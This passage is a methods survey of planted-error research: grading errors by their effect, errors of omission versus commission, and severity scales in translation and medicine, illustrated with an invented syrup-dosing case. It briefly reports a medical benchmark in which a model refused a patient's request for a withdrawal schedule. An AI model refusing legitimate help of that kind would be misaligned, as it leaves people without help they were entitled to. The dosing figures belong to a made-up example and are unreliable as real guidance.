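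That division is probably too lopsided. Changing the wording in the same arithmetic tasks produced a rate of at most about 24%, so the type of error mattered a good deal there. Still, difficulty clearly has a large effect. Within MMLU, where the format and types of error were the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

The same kind of edit can produce mostly local errors in easy problems and many answer-changing errors in hard ones. A researcher who plants an error and lets a model finish the working therefore can't assume the error's grade and has to check each answer.

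An error's classification can also depend on which part of the output the researcher treats as the outcome. Reasoning models write out their "thinking" and then a separate answer for the user. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the thinking of several reasoning models. For three versions of DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K problems, the thinking still contained the error but the final answer was correct in 55 to 78% of cases. In one example, the thinking concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the user the correct answer, $18. The planted error was answer-changing if the outcome is the conclusion of the thinking, but local if the outcome is the answer the user saw.

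The models' own errors led to wrong final answers much more often than planted ones did. On GSM8K problems with nothing planted, the smallest of the three models reached a wrong conclusion in its thinking in 17.5% of cases, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those. This is probably because the planted errors fell mostly on problems the model could solve, while its own errors came on problems it found hard. Planted errors may therefore look less consequential than natural ones even when they are the same type of mistake.

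Evidence conflicts on whether early or late errors do more damage. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) describes changing a number slightly or reversing an operator at different points in a solution, and argues that reasoning is especially fragile in its late stages. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a large drop in accuracy after an error in the first step.

The difference may come from what each experiment put into the step. In the experiment on first steps, the opening step already contained all the reasoning needed for the answer, and the error replaced the result with a number off by 1 or 10. This is closer to stating a wrong answer at the start than to making a small mistake early on.

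The same experiment shows why a control is needed. Even when the first step was correct, the model didn't always finish with the right answer, so some wrong answers after a planted error would have occurred anyway. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) adds another comparison: it tests harmless changes, such as a paraphrase of the working, as well as a wrong step. If answers change just as often after a paraphrase, the error isn't what changed them.

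### Translation errors in test questions

Errors in a question can also change the answer. Researchers often compare language models in many languages by machine-translating an English benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied how much translation errors lower the scores. The errors weren't planted, but the outcome was easy to measure because each model either answered the translated question correctly or didn't.

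Thellmann and colleagues' main analysis covered eight models and 651 translated questions. Four other language models marked the translation errors. The tested models answered questions with at least one error correctly an estimated 6 to 8 percentage points less often, depending on which model had marked the errors. This estimate adjusts for the language, the benchmark, the model being tested, faults in the English original, and whether the model could answer the English version. On questions that the tested model had answered correctly in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points.

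The marking scheme separated major errors, which change the meaning or could mislead, from minor ones, which largely preserve it. The accuracy analysis combined the two, counting a question as faulty if it had at least one error of either grade. The 6 to 8 point drop is therefore an average over both, and the study doesn't show whether major errors lower accuracy more than minor ones.

Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not show that the errors caused the whole drop. The marking models agreed poorly with professional translators about where the errors were, with scores from 0.13 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, yet they all gave similar estimates of the damage. This could mean that the effect is robust, or that questions with awkward wording attract both error marks and wrong answers.

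For 225 items in nine languages, professional translators wrote a minimally corrected version wherever they found errors. Comparing models' results on the original and corrected versions would help settle this.

Examples from Thellmann and colleagues show why measuring an error's effect might give a different result from judging it. In a Slovenian version of a multiple-choice question, two different options became identical, so the question was partly unanswerable. A Danish version of a maths problem turned two miles into 3 km, which changes the number in the calculation. A Romanian version turned pounds into kilograms throughout a problem about the price of nuts. Thellmann and colleagues list this as invalidating the original calculation, but a consistent change of unit probably leaves the number the same, in which case a repair test would grade the error as local.

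Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how the eight models would rank without translation errors, and found almost no change. This is weak evidence that translation errors affect all models equally. Their statistical model applies the same effect to every tested model, apart from small differences due to each model's starting accuracy, so it was unlikely to produce a different ranking.

An automatic check can miss answer-changing errors of this kind. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a maths question whose translations kept the number in "13 puppies" but dropped the attribute saying which puppies the number referred to. A check that compared the numbers in the two versions didn't detect the omission. In another case, a reviewer who read a question in Chinese concluded that a model had solved the problem it was given, although its answer didn't match the key.

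### Errors aimed at a paper's main claim

Scientific papers rarely have a final answer to compare, so a planted error has to change something else. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) chose the paper's key claims. They had two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, list the main claims of each of 623 papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. For every claim, the model that listed it then altered one or more passages to introduce a single error that would undermine the claim. The instructions asked for a core conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone.

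Xi and colleagues then filtered the errors heavily. The model that wrote each error checked whether it was valid and whether it was too easy to find. Xi and colleagues then told a fresh copy of the model that someone had broken a claim in the altered paper, had it search for the error, and discarded every error it found.

| Errors remaining | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
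| At the start | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the check for validity | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After the model removed errors it judged too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After removing edits that didn't match the paper's text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After removing errors the model found by itself | 1,560 | 632 |
| After removing papers that failed to compile | 1,287 | 468 |

The final set has one error per paper, 448 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 from GPT 5. Five models then read the altered papers and could each name up to ten suspicious passages. GPT 5 did best and named the planted error in 39.1% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was last with 19.8%.

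Researchers with graduate training in machine learning checked 59 errors each from Gemini and GPT 5, and accepted 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT 5's as real scientific errors. The rest restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or pointed to a limitation already in the paper. Those edits resemble equivalent mutants, so a reviewer would be right to ignore them.

The check established that the edits were errors, but not that they made the claims fail. A paper may support its main claim with several experiments or with both a proof and an experiment. An error that ruins one of these is local if the others still support the claim. To run the repair test, Xi and colleagues would have had to give experts the original and the altered paper and ask whether each one supported the claim. The instructions make it likely that most of the 713 errors are serious, but the label "claim-invalidating"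 comes from those instructions, not from the check.

The filters also favored subtle errors, as the three-attempt rule did in the CriticGPT study. They removed 93% of GPT 5's errors before the papers were compiled, mostly because GPT 5 itself rated them too easy to spot, so the 39.1% catch rate applies to subtle errors.

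## Errors of omission and errors of commission

An error of omission is something needed that is missing from an output, and an error of commission is something wrong in it. Three of the four Halvorin errors are commissions, and the fourth, the deleted limit of four doses a day, is an omission.

### Omissions at every grade

The repair test also works on omissions, where the repair is to put the missing text back. Errors of omission and errors of commission both occur at all three grades.

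| Grade | Commission | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | "Halvroin" | No full stop after the last sentence |
| Local | Strength given as 25 mg per mL, volume still right | Strength missing, so the answer goes straight from 300 mg to 12.5 mL |
| Answer-changing | 360 mg, so 15 mL | No daily limit |

Restoring the missing strength adds a claim but leaves the volume at 12.5 mL, so the omission is local even though the flawed copy contains no false statement.

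An answer key for this question would probably list only the volume, so the copy without the limit would count as correct and its error as local. That copy may still do the most harm of the four. A parent who gives the wrong dose four times a day gives 1,440 mg, 20% more than the daily maximum of 1,200 mg. A parent who gives the right dose six times a day gives 1,800 mg, 50% more than the maximum. But the omission does no harm if the parent would never have given a fifth dose, so the consequence of an omission can vary a lot between readers.

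### Who decides what should be there

A grader can check a false sentence against the facts, but judging an omission requires a standard for what the text should contain, which somebody has to set. The correct Halvorin answer doesn't mention the syrup's flavour or what to do if the child vomits up a dose. Nobody would count the flavour as an omission, but a pharmacist might count the advice about vomiting.

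An expert's version of the same text is an imperfect standard for finding omissions, because experts leave things out too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the notes that AI scribes draft from conversations between doctors and patients. They also compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the conversations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one collection, the notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies, and missing facts were the most common kind.

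They therefore used the transcript as the standard and had models list the facts it established. The models recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had already listed for consultations the team invented. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is stricter than good medical practice, because a doctor can reasonably leave some facts out of a short note.

Medical advice has no transcript to compare it with, so the standard has to come from an expert's judgement. For *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) wrote 60 medical scenarios and a reference answer for each. In one scenario, a patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of tablets left, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks, and asks for a schedule for coming off the drug. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule in all five graded answers, although it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested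 ways to get a prescription. The benchmark treats the missing schedule as a harmful omission, but its own reference answer describes ten days as too short for a safe full withdrawal, and no guideline validates the particular schedule it proposes. Another physician could reasonably see less harm in the refusal.

How a standard is worded matters as much as who writes it. Gringras had two models score responses for harm from omission. Claude Opus 4.6, following a detailed protocol, found some in 551 responses. Gemini 3 Flash found none in 477 of those 551, using a rubric that gives at most one point out of four to a refusal that directs the user to help they can actually get. Two physicians applied Gemini's rubric to 100 responses and agreed with Gemini about as closely as they agreed with each other, or more closely, so the gap probably comes more from the rubric than from the model.

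### Borderline cases

Deleting one word can create an error of commission. Without "not", the last sentence of the Halvorin answer becomes "Do give it more than four times a day." The researcher only removed a word, but the result is a false and dangerous instruction. Since a rater sees the finished text and not the edit, it makes more sense to classify the text, which here contains an error of commission.

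A half-truth is an error of omission, because fixing it means adding a sentence rather than correcting one. Suppose children with kidney disease must not take Halvorin, and an answer reads "Most children take Halvorin without any problems." The sentence is true, but a parent whose child has kidney disease will draw the wrong conclusion. If the answer read "Any child can take Halvorin", leaving out the exception would make the claim false, and the error would be one of commission. Li and colleagues' category of "omitted conditions" includes both kinds of error, because dropping a condition often makes a true claim too broad.

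Whether a missing edge case in code counts as an omission or a commission depends on whether the grader looks at the program's text or its behaviour. For example, a function might multiply a patient's weight in kilograms by 15 to get the dose in milligrams, for a medicine with a maximum single dose of 1,000 mg. If the programmer forgot the maximum, a reviewer reading the code sees a missing line, which is an omission. A nurse who enters a weight of 80 kg sees a wrong dose of 1,200 mg, which is a commission. Either classification is defensible as long as the study applies it consistently. A missing line is not always an error, however. If the clinic treats only children under 30 kg, every dose is below 450 mg and the function needs no maximum.

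One bad recommendation can also count as two errors. In one case from the medical benchmark NOHARM, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion, and one model recommended a cautious further infusion. If the list of appropriate actions includes cancelling the next infusion and the list of harmful ones includes going ahead, this advice counts as both an omission and a commission. Researchers who count errors need a rule for such pairs.

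### "Omission error" in research on automation

Psychologists who study how pilots and other operators work with automated aids use "omission error" in a different sense, to mean an operator's failure to act because the aid gave no warning. They use "commission error" to mean that an operator acted on a wrong instruction from the aid.

"Omission" and "commission" can describe what a person did or, in a planted-error study, what is wrong with a text. If an AI checking tool raises no alarm about the Halvorin answer with the wrong dose, and a pharmacist who relies on the tool approves it, the wrong dose is an error of commission in the text, but the pharmacist has made an error of omission. Anyone comparing the two literatures has to check which usage each study follows.

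### Omissions that models make unprompted

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced NOHARM in *First, do NOHARM*, whose current version includes results from 2026 models. They started from 100 cases based on requests that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scored 7 or more counted as an omission, and recommending one that scored 3 or less counted as a commission. An error was severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

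The models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Part of that share comes from the method. The model can omit any appropriate action on the list, while a commission requires it to recommend one of the harmful actions. Wu and colleagues found that the program that compared answers with the list often scored an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. The program still agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told. Omissions can still be serious. Wu and colleagues calculated that recommending nothing, which can err only by omission, would have the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

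In clinical summaries, omissions are usually less serious individually than errors of commission, but more numerous. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A hallucination was a statement in the note that the transcript didn't support.

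| | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 49,590 in the transcripts | 12,999 in the notes |
| Errors | 1,712 (3.45%) | 191 (1.47%) |
| Major errors | 286 (16.7% of omissions) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Major errors per note | 0.64 | 0.19 |

The omission rate of 3.45% and the hallucination rate of 1.47% have different denominators, because the doctors could find omissions only by checking whether each relevant sentence in the transcript was reflected in the note. The counts per note are easier to compare. A hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major, but 77% of major errors were omissions. Reporting only average severity would make omissions look like the smaller problem.

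The totals also depend on the prompt. In one series of experiments, Asgari and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times and reduced the major omissions in 25 notes from 61 to none. They point out that a summary has to leave some things out, and who will read it determines how much it should omit.

### Planting by deletion

To plant an omission, a researcher deletes a piece of needed content everywhere it appears and edits the surrounding text so that no gap shows. The Halvorin dose limit is a separate sentence at the end, so the researcher can delete it without editing anything else. Deleting the syrup's strength requires an edit. The original reads "Give 300 mg of Halvorin. The syrup contains 24 mg per mL, so that is 12.5 mL." Without the strength, "so that is 12.5 mL" no longer follows. The researcher could rewrite the passage as "Give 300 mg of Halvorin, which is 12.5 mL."

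If a researcher deletes content without smoothing the surrounding text enough, the deletion leaves a clue, such as a numbered list that jumps from 3 to 5, and a rater may notice the clue without noticing what is missing. Smoothing the text too much can add a second error. For example, the sentence "Give 300 mg of Halvorin, which is always 12.5 mL" would be wrong for any other strength of syrup.

Omissions are harder to plant in long documents because the same fact often appears in more than one place. In the notes Fox and colleagues worked on, 574 of 1,791 facts were repeated, including over half of the facts they graded most important. They tried to remove every trace of a fact in 126 cases, and a panel of models confirmed only 71 of these removals. Most of the other 55 failed because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

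Fox and colleagues made partial deletions as well as complete ones. In a partial deletion, a fragment of the fact or a second mention of it survives. Including only complete deletions would have made the benchmark unrepresentative, because facts that appear only once are easier to remove and, in these notes, less likely to be important. The final benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each a flawed note and the same note without the error, and 298 of the flawed notes have an omission.

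Omissions are also hard to grade. To judge how much a missing warning matters, a grader has to guess whether the reader already knew about the danger, whereas a wrong dose can be graded by what would happen to a child who took it. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how important the same facts were, the models agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Agreement was much better with a written rubric, but the team had also changed one of the graders and the set of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement.

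Omissions are also harder to match to raters' comments, because a rater can't underline a missing sentence as they would a wrong number. If a rater writes "Add the usual safety information" about the Halvorin answer, it isn't clear whether they noticed the missing limit. Counting the comment gives credit for a remark that would fit almost any medical answer, but rejecting it may penalize a pharmacist who knew exactly what was missing. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by deciding in advance what a comment must mention, such as the number of doses a day. They also need a rule for comments that ask for content the original answer never had.

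### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Litvak turned to deletion because inserted mistakes were too easy to find. To choose the 100 errors, Litvak built a list of 62 types of error in experimental psychology, drawing on existing lists such as INSPECT-SR, a checklist for spotting problematic clinical trials. The types ranged from statistical mistakes to doubts about whether a measure captures what it is supposed to and whether the results apply to other people. Each paper received ten errors. With fewer than two errors per type, the study can't give a reliable catch rate for any one type.

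The models caught the errors in the first version of the benchmark so easily that their scores didn't separate one model from another. Litvak then deleted material as well as altering it. One paper lost a statistical transformation that its meta-analysis needed, and another lost the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

| System | Errors caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
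| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 |
| Refine.ink (commercial reviewing tool) | 57 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial reviewing tool) | 30 |

Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors between systems, and newer models have appeared since these tests, which ran between March and June 2026. The errors that every system missed are more informative. Together, the eleven systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. If the systems had missed errors independently and at random, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so the seven must have had something in common that made them hard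 to catch.

One of the seven removed a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, along with its details of preregistration (a public record of the analysis plan, made before the study). Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about unreported measures. That is reasonable, but many published psychology papers have never included such statements, so a reviewer might not see their absence as an error. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so it doesn't give separate catch rates for omissions and commissions. Litvak also didn't check all 100 errors by hand.

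### Models looking for missing text

Models can struggle to find a deletion even when they have the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave models both versions and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model named with the share of named lines that were really missing, so a model couldn't do well by copying the whole original.

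On AbsenceBench, the best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6. No model scored above 40 on code changes. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5. A short program could compare the two versions of an AbsenceBench document perfectly.

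Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted one leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. With its extra reasoning mode off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. But the marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader, so the improvement is only weak evidence that attention is the cause.

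These results are old for a fast-moving field. When *Croissant Tasks* (2026) repeated the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available, so it used Claude 4 Sonnet. Fu and colleagues also caution that a model could solve their task without being able to notice a missing argument or piece of evidence, because their deletions were literal and the model could compare the text with the original.

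The clinical benchmark is closer to a rater's real job, since the judges had the transcript but no complete note to compare with. Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the intact version of the same note, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight AI judge designs, the figure was 79 to 94% for added or altered content and 50 to 63% for omissions. When the judges saw one note at a time, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than intact notes. The errors of commission were created in an earlier round than most of the omissions, but the gap was slightly wider when the comparison included only the newer omissions.

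Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several judgements changed how readily the judges objected, but made them no better at distinguishing notes with omissions from intact ones. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note than when they were asked generally what was missing. One version of this method caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of the intact notes. It was not at all reliable when a fact removed from one part of the note still appeared in another.

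### Whether people notice absences

People and animals learn more easily from a feature that is present than from one that is absent. In experiments by Jenkins and Sainsbury around 1970, pigeons saw two displays that were identical except for one small mark. They readily learned to peck at the marked display when it signalled food, but mostly failed to learn when the unmarked display signalled food instead. Later experiments found that people, too, are slower to work out a rule that depends on something being missing.

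In a 1978 study closer to reviewing, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how likely each branch was, including a branch for all other problems. When the researchers removed several major causes, people should have raised their estimate for the "other" branch to cover them. They raised it only slightly, and car mechanics made the same mistake.

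These findings suggest that human raters would miss omissions more often than commissions, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Fox and colleagues cite only one planted-error comparison, by Biro and colleagues (2025), but in it physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Physicians know what a clinical note should contain, such as allergies and current medicines, which may give them a mental checklist that people in the laboratory experiments didn't have. One study can't show whether that is the reason, or whether reviewers in other fields would do as well.

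User feedback is of limited help in measuring how often people catch omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commenting on AI summaries of patients' records reported missing information more often than hallucinations. Physicians can evidently notice omissions, but the total number was unknown, so their reports don't give a catch rate. Litvak and Fu and colleagues tested only AI systems.

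A fair test with human raters would use the same fact for both kinds of error. The researcher would delete the limit of four doses a day from one copy of the Halvorin answer and change it to six in another. Either copy could lead a parent to give six doses, so any difference in catch rates would come from the form of the error more than from its consequence. Other raters would review the intact answer to measure the false-alarm rate.

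## Severity scales and who assigns the grade

The repair test shows whether an error changed the outcome, but not how bad the change is. A 20% overdose of Halvorin and a tenfold overdose both count as answer-changing errors. To separate them, a researcher needs a severity scale and somebody to apply it. The best-known scales come from translation and medicine, and they don't all measure the same thing.

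### Translation errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a system for scoring translations by their errors. An evaluator marks each error in a sample of text, records its type, such as a mistranslation or a grammar mistake, and assigns it a severity level that carries penalty points. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes four severity levels.

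| Level | Meaning | Default points |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or an error that isn't the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is for its purpose | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on the same qualities, because the meaning changes or the error is in a prominent place | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

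W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines severity as an error's effect on the usability of the text, so the same misspelling could be minor in the middle of a page and major in the title. The critical level also covers real-world harm.

Google researchers Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) dropped the critical level when they adapted MQM for a large study of news translations, *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They thought graders would find it hard to separate critical errors from major ones, because the difference often depends on what the text is for. They described a major error as one that "may confuse or mislead the reader", and a minor error as one that wouldn't mislead anybody but "would be noticed". The scale therefore depends partly on how noticeable an error is, and a harmless error that few readers would notice fits neither level.

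Some scales define one level by the flaw and another by its effect. The instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) have two levels. An error is minor if the style, grammar or choice of words "could be better/more natural", and major if it seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or reduces its usability. A grammar mistake that reverses the meaning of a sentence fits both definitions.

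### Machine-written text

Scarecrow, the 2021 scheme from *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, grades errors by how much they hinder the reader. The middle of its three levels is "Understandable, but difficult". Crowd workers marked more than 41,000 passages in about 1,300 paragraphs and graded each passage. The researchers released these grades but hardly analysed them, though they left the mildest grammar errors out of some counts.

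The scheme suited models that often wrote incoherent paragraphs. It is less useful for current models, whose worst errors are usually easy to read.

### Medication errors

Hospitals often grade medication errors by the harm that followed. The index of the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, in its current version from NCC MERP (2022), has nine categories:

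- **A:** circumstances that could cause an error.
- **B:** an error that didn't reach the patient.
- **C and D:** an error that reached the patient without causing harm. In D, staff had to monitor the patient to confirm this, or step in to prevent harm.
- **E to H:** an error that may have caused harm, from temporary harm that needed treatment (E) to a patient who needed life support (H).
- **I:** an error that may have contributed to a death.

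NCC MERP describes the index as classifying an error "according to the severity of the outcome", so the same written answer could get different grades depending on luck. If a pharmacist stops a parent from giving a wrong dose of 15 mL of Halvorin, the error is category B. If the child takes it and is fine, the error is category C, and if the child ends up on a ventilator, it is category H.

A planted error never reaches a patient, so under this wording it couldn't rank above B. Researchers can instead ask graders to assume that the error did reach the patient, so that the scale measures possible harm rather than actual harm. Hospital researchers use the index both ways and don't always state which. Graders of possible harm also need to know whether to imagine a typical patient or a particular one, because a 20% overdose might do nothing to most children but injure one with a damaged liver.

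*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) measured how consistently people apply the index. Its 101 participants, all contacts of a medication-error database, graded 27 written scenarios. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. It rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the nine categories into six. Giving people a decision guide, on paper or on a computer, did not change agreement. Real records are harder to grade than short scenarios, though. When pharmacists and physicians graded 30 errors from patients' charts in a separate study, kappa was below 0.4.

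### Points set by physicians

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 to test chat assistants, gives points to particular features of an answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria each. A criterion describes something that an answer should or shouldn't do, and is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model decides whether the answer meets each one. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the calculation:

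score = total points for the criteria met ÷ total positive points available.

Suppose a physician writes four criteria for the Halvorin question: the answer gives the right volume (+8), states the daily limit (+6), states the correct strength of the syrup (+3), or recommends too large a dose (−9). An answer can earn at most 17 points.

| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled name | 8 + 6 + 3 = 17 | 100% |
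| Wrong strength | 8 + 6 = 14 | 82% |
| Missing limit | 8 + 3 = 11 | 65% |
| Wrong dose | 6 + 3 − 9 = 0 | 0% |

An answer with the wrong dose loses 17 points, because it misses the 8 for the right volume and also gets the penalty. An answer with the omission loses only the 6 points that the missing content would have earned. Whether this difference is fair depends on how much harm a fifth or sixth dose would do, which the physician has to judge when choosing the points.

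Points for good features can also offset penalties for dangerous ones. If the physician adds criteria worth 12 points for storage advice and warning signs, and the answer with the wrong dose meets them all, its score rises from 0 to 12 out of 29, or 41%, even though it still recommends an overdose. Descriptions of HealthBench differ on how to treat negative scores. The calculation in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises a negative score to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows negative scores for individual conversations. With a floor at zero, an answer with two terrible errors can score the same as an answer with one.

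Physicians also checked HealthBench's grading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that they judged only whether an answer met a criterion, so their agreement doesn't show whether another physician would have given the overdose −9 points or −4.

*WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, uses the same 23 criteria for every question. An answer earns 6 points for passing one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it. The penalty depends on the kind of flaw, so an answer loses 1 point for a formatting failure whether or not the bad formatting confuses anyone.

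The four main scales would grade the Halvorin answer with the wrong dose quite differently.

| Scale | What it grades | Likely grade for the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| MQM | Effect on the reader, plus serious harm at the top level | Major, or critical if the grader thinks 20% too much is dangerous |
| Scarecrow | How hard the text is to read | 1, the lowest level |
| NCC MERP index | What happened to the patient | Anything from B to I |
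| HealthBench | A physician's view of how much a feature of the answer matters | Whatever the physician wrote, here −9 and the loss of 8 |

### How weights decide a comparison

Points turn a list of errors into one number, and the choice of points can decide which of two texts looks better. Suppose text A has six minor errors, text B has one major error, and a lower total is better. Text B looks better only if a major error gets less than six times as many points as a minor one.

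| Points for minor and major errors | Text A | Text B | Better text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 1 and 10 | 6 | 10 | A |

Text B scores better whenever a major error is weighted less than six minor ones. If the texts are travel brochures, six clumsy sentences may well be worse than one wrong museum closing time. If they are medicine leaflets and the major error turns "before meals" into "after meals", most people would choose text A. Setting the weights therefore involves a judgment about what the text is for.

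Smaller rules can also change the result. Freitag and colleagues gave minor punctuation errors only 0.1 points, so if all six errors in text A were stray commas, it would score 0.6 and win easily even if a major error counted for 5 points. They also had translators mark at most five errors per segment, usually a sentence or two. If text A were a single segment with six ordinary minor errors, it would score 5 and the texts would tie.

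Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell them apart. That is a sensible reason for a competition between systems, but it isn't evidence that a major error does five times as much damage as a minor one. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights and found that 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors gave the most stable ranking, but the correlation was only 0.27, and about 0.05 for each of the other sets.

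Researchers disagree on which weights MQM recommends. That comparison treats 1, 5 and 10 as the standard weights, while *Human Evaluation of English--Irish Transformer-Based NMT* (2024) gives the recommended default as 1 for minor and 10 for major errors. Freitag and colleagues report recommended scores of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. The newer default of 1, 5 and 25 also appears in *LQM* (2026), a scheme in which people mark the errors and choose the severity. The European Parliament's translation service uses 50, 150 and 1,500, according to the Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024). A critical error can therefore carry 10, 25, 30 or 100 times the weight of a minor one.

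Evenly spaced points penalize serious errors much less heavily. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a model grades each translation error from 1, for a slight change of wording, to 4, for a distortion that makes the translation unfaithful, and the score is the negative of the sum. Five slight changes of wording can therefore lower the score more than one such distortion.

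The pass mark is another choice. Lommel and colleagues give examples of customers who accept 5 penalty points per thousand words in a legal translation and 28 in technical help that users write for each other. A thousand-word help text whose only error is critical would have 25 points and pass. Many systems avoid this by failing any text with a critical error, whatever its total.

The same problem affects planted-error studies that weight the catch rate. Suppose a researcher plants six minor errors and one major one. One rater catches only the six minor errors, and another catches only the major one. With weights of 1 and 5, the first rater scores 6 of 11 points (55%) and the second scores 5 of 11 (45%). With weights of 1 and 10, their rates are 37.5% and 62.5%. The researcher can avoid choosing between these results by reporting a separate catch rate for each grade.

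### Grades from the person who planted the error

The person who planted an error can grade it quickly because they know exactly what they changed and what they meant it to do. But they may grade the effect they intended instead of the actual one. A contractor who writes a bug to crash a program may call it serious without noticing that another line stops the crash. Someone paid to plant serious errors also has a reason to grade them as serious. The person who planted the error is even less able to judge how subtle it is, because they can't read the text as someone who doesn't know where the error is.

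It helps to have a second person assess the severity grade. In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, the pharmacist who found a problem with a patient's medicines graded its severity, and an independent pharmacist then reassessed the grade. They discussed any disagreement and brought in a third pharmacist if they couldn't settle it. In a planted-error study, the second grader should work without seeing the original grade, which could influence theirs.

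### Independent graders who know where the error is

Another option is to have the error graded by people who had no part in planting it. Graders should be told where the error is, because they may miss it if they have to search, and the grade would then depend partly on how subtle the error is. But pointing out an error can also make it look more important.

In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients* (2017), Hermanspann, Schoberer and colleagues studied 118 errors in orders for intravenous feeding of babies and children. A pharmacist at a German hospital had found the errors and corrected them before anyone prepared the feeds. Three senior doctors from other hospitals graded each error on the NCC MERP index as if it had reached the patient. They saw the child's age, weight, medicines and recent laboratory results, but not the child's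 identity or what happened afterwards.

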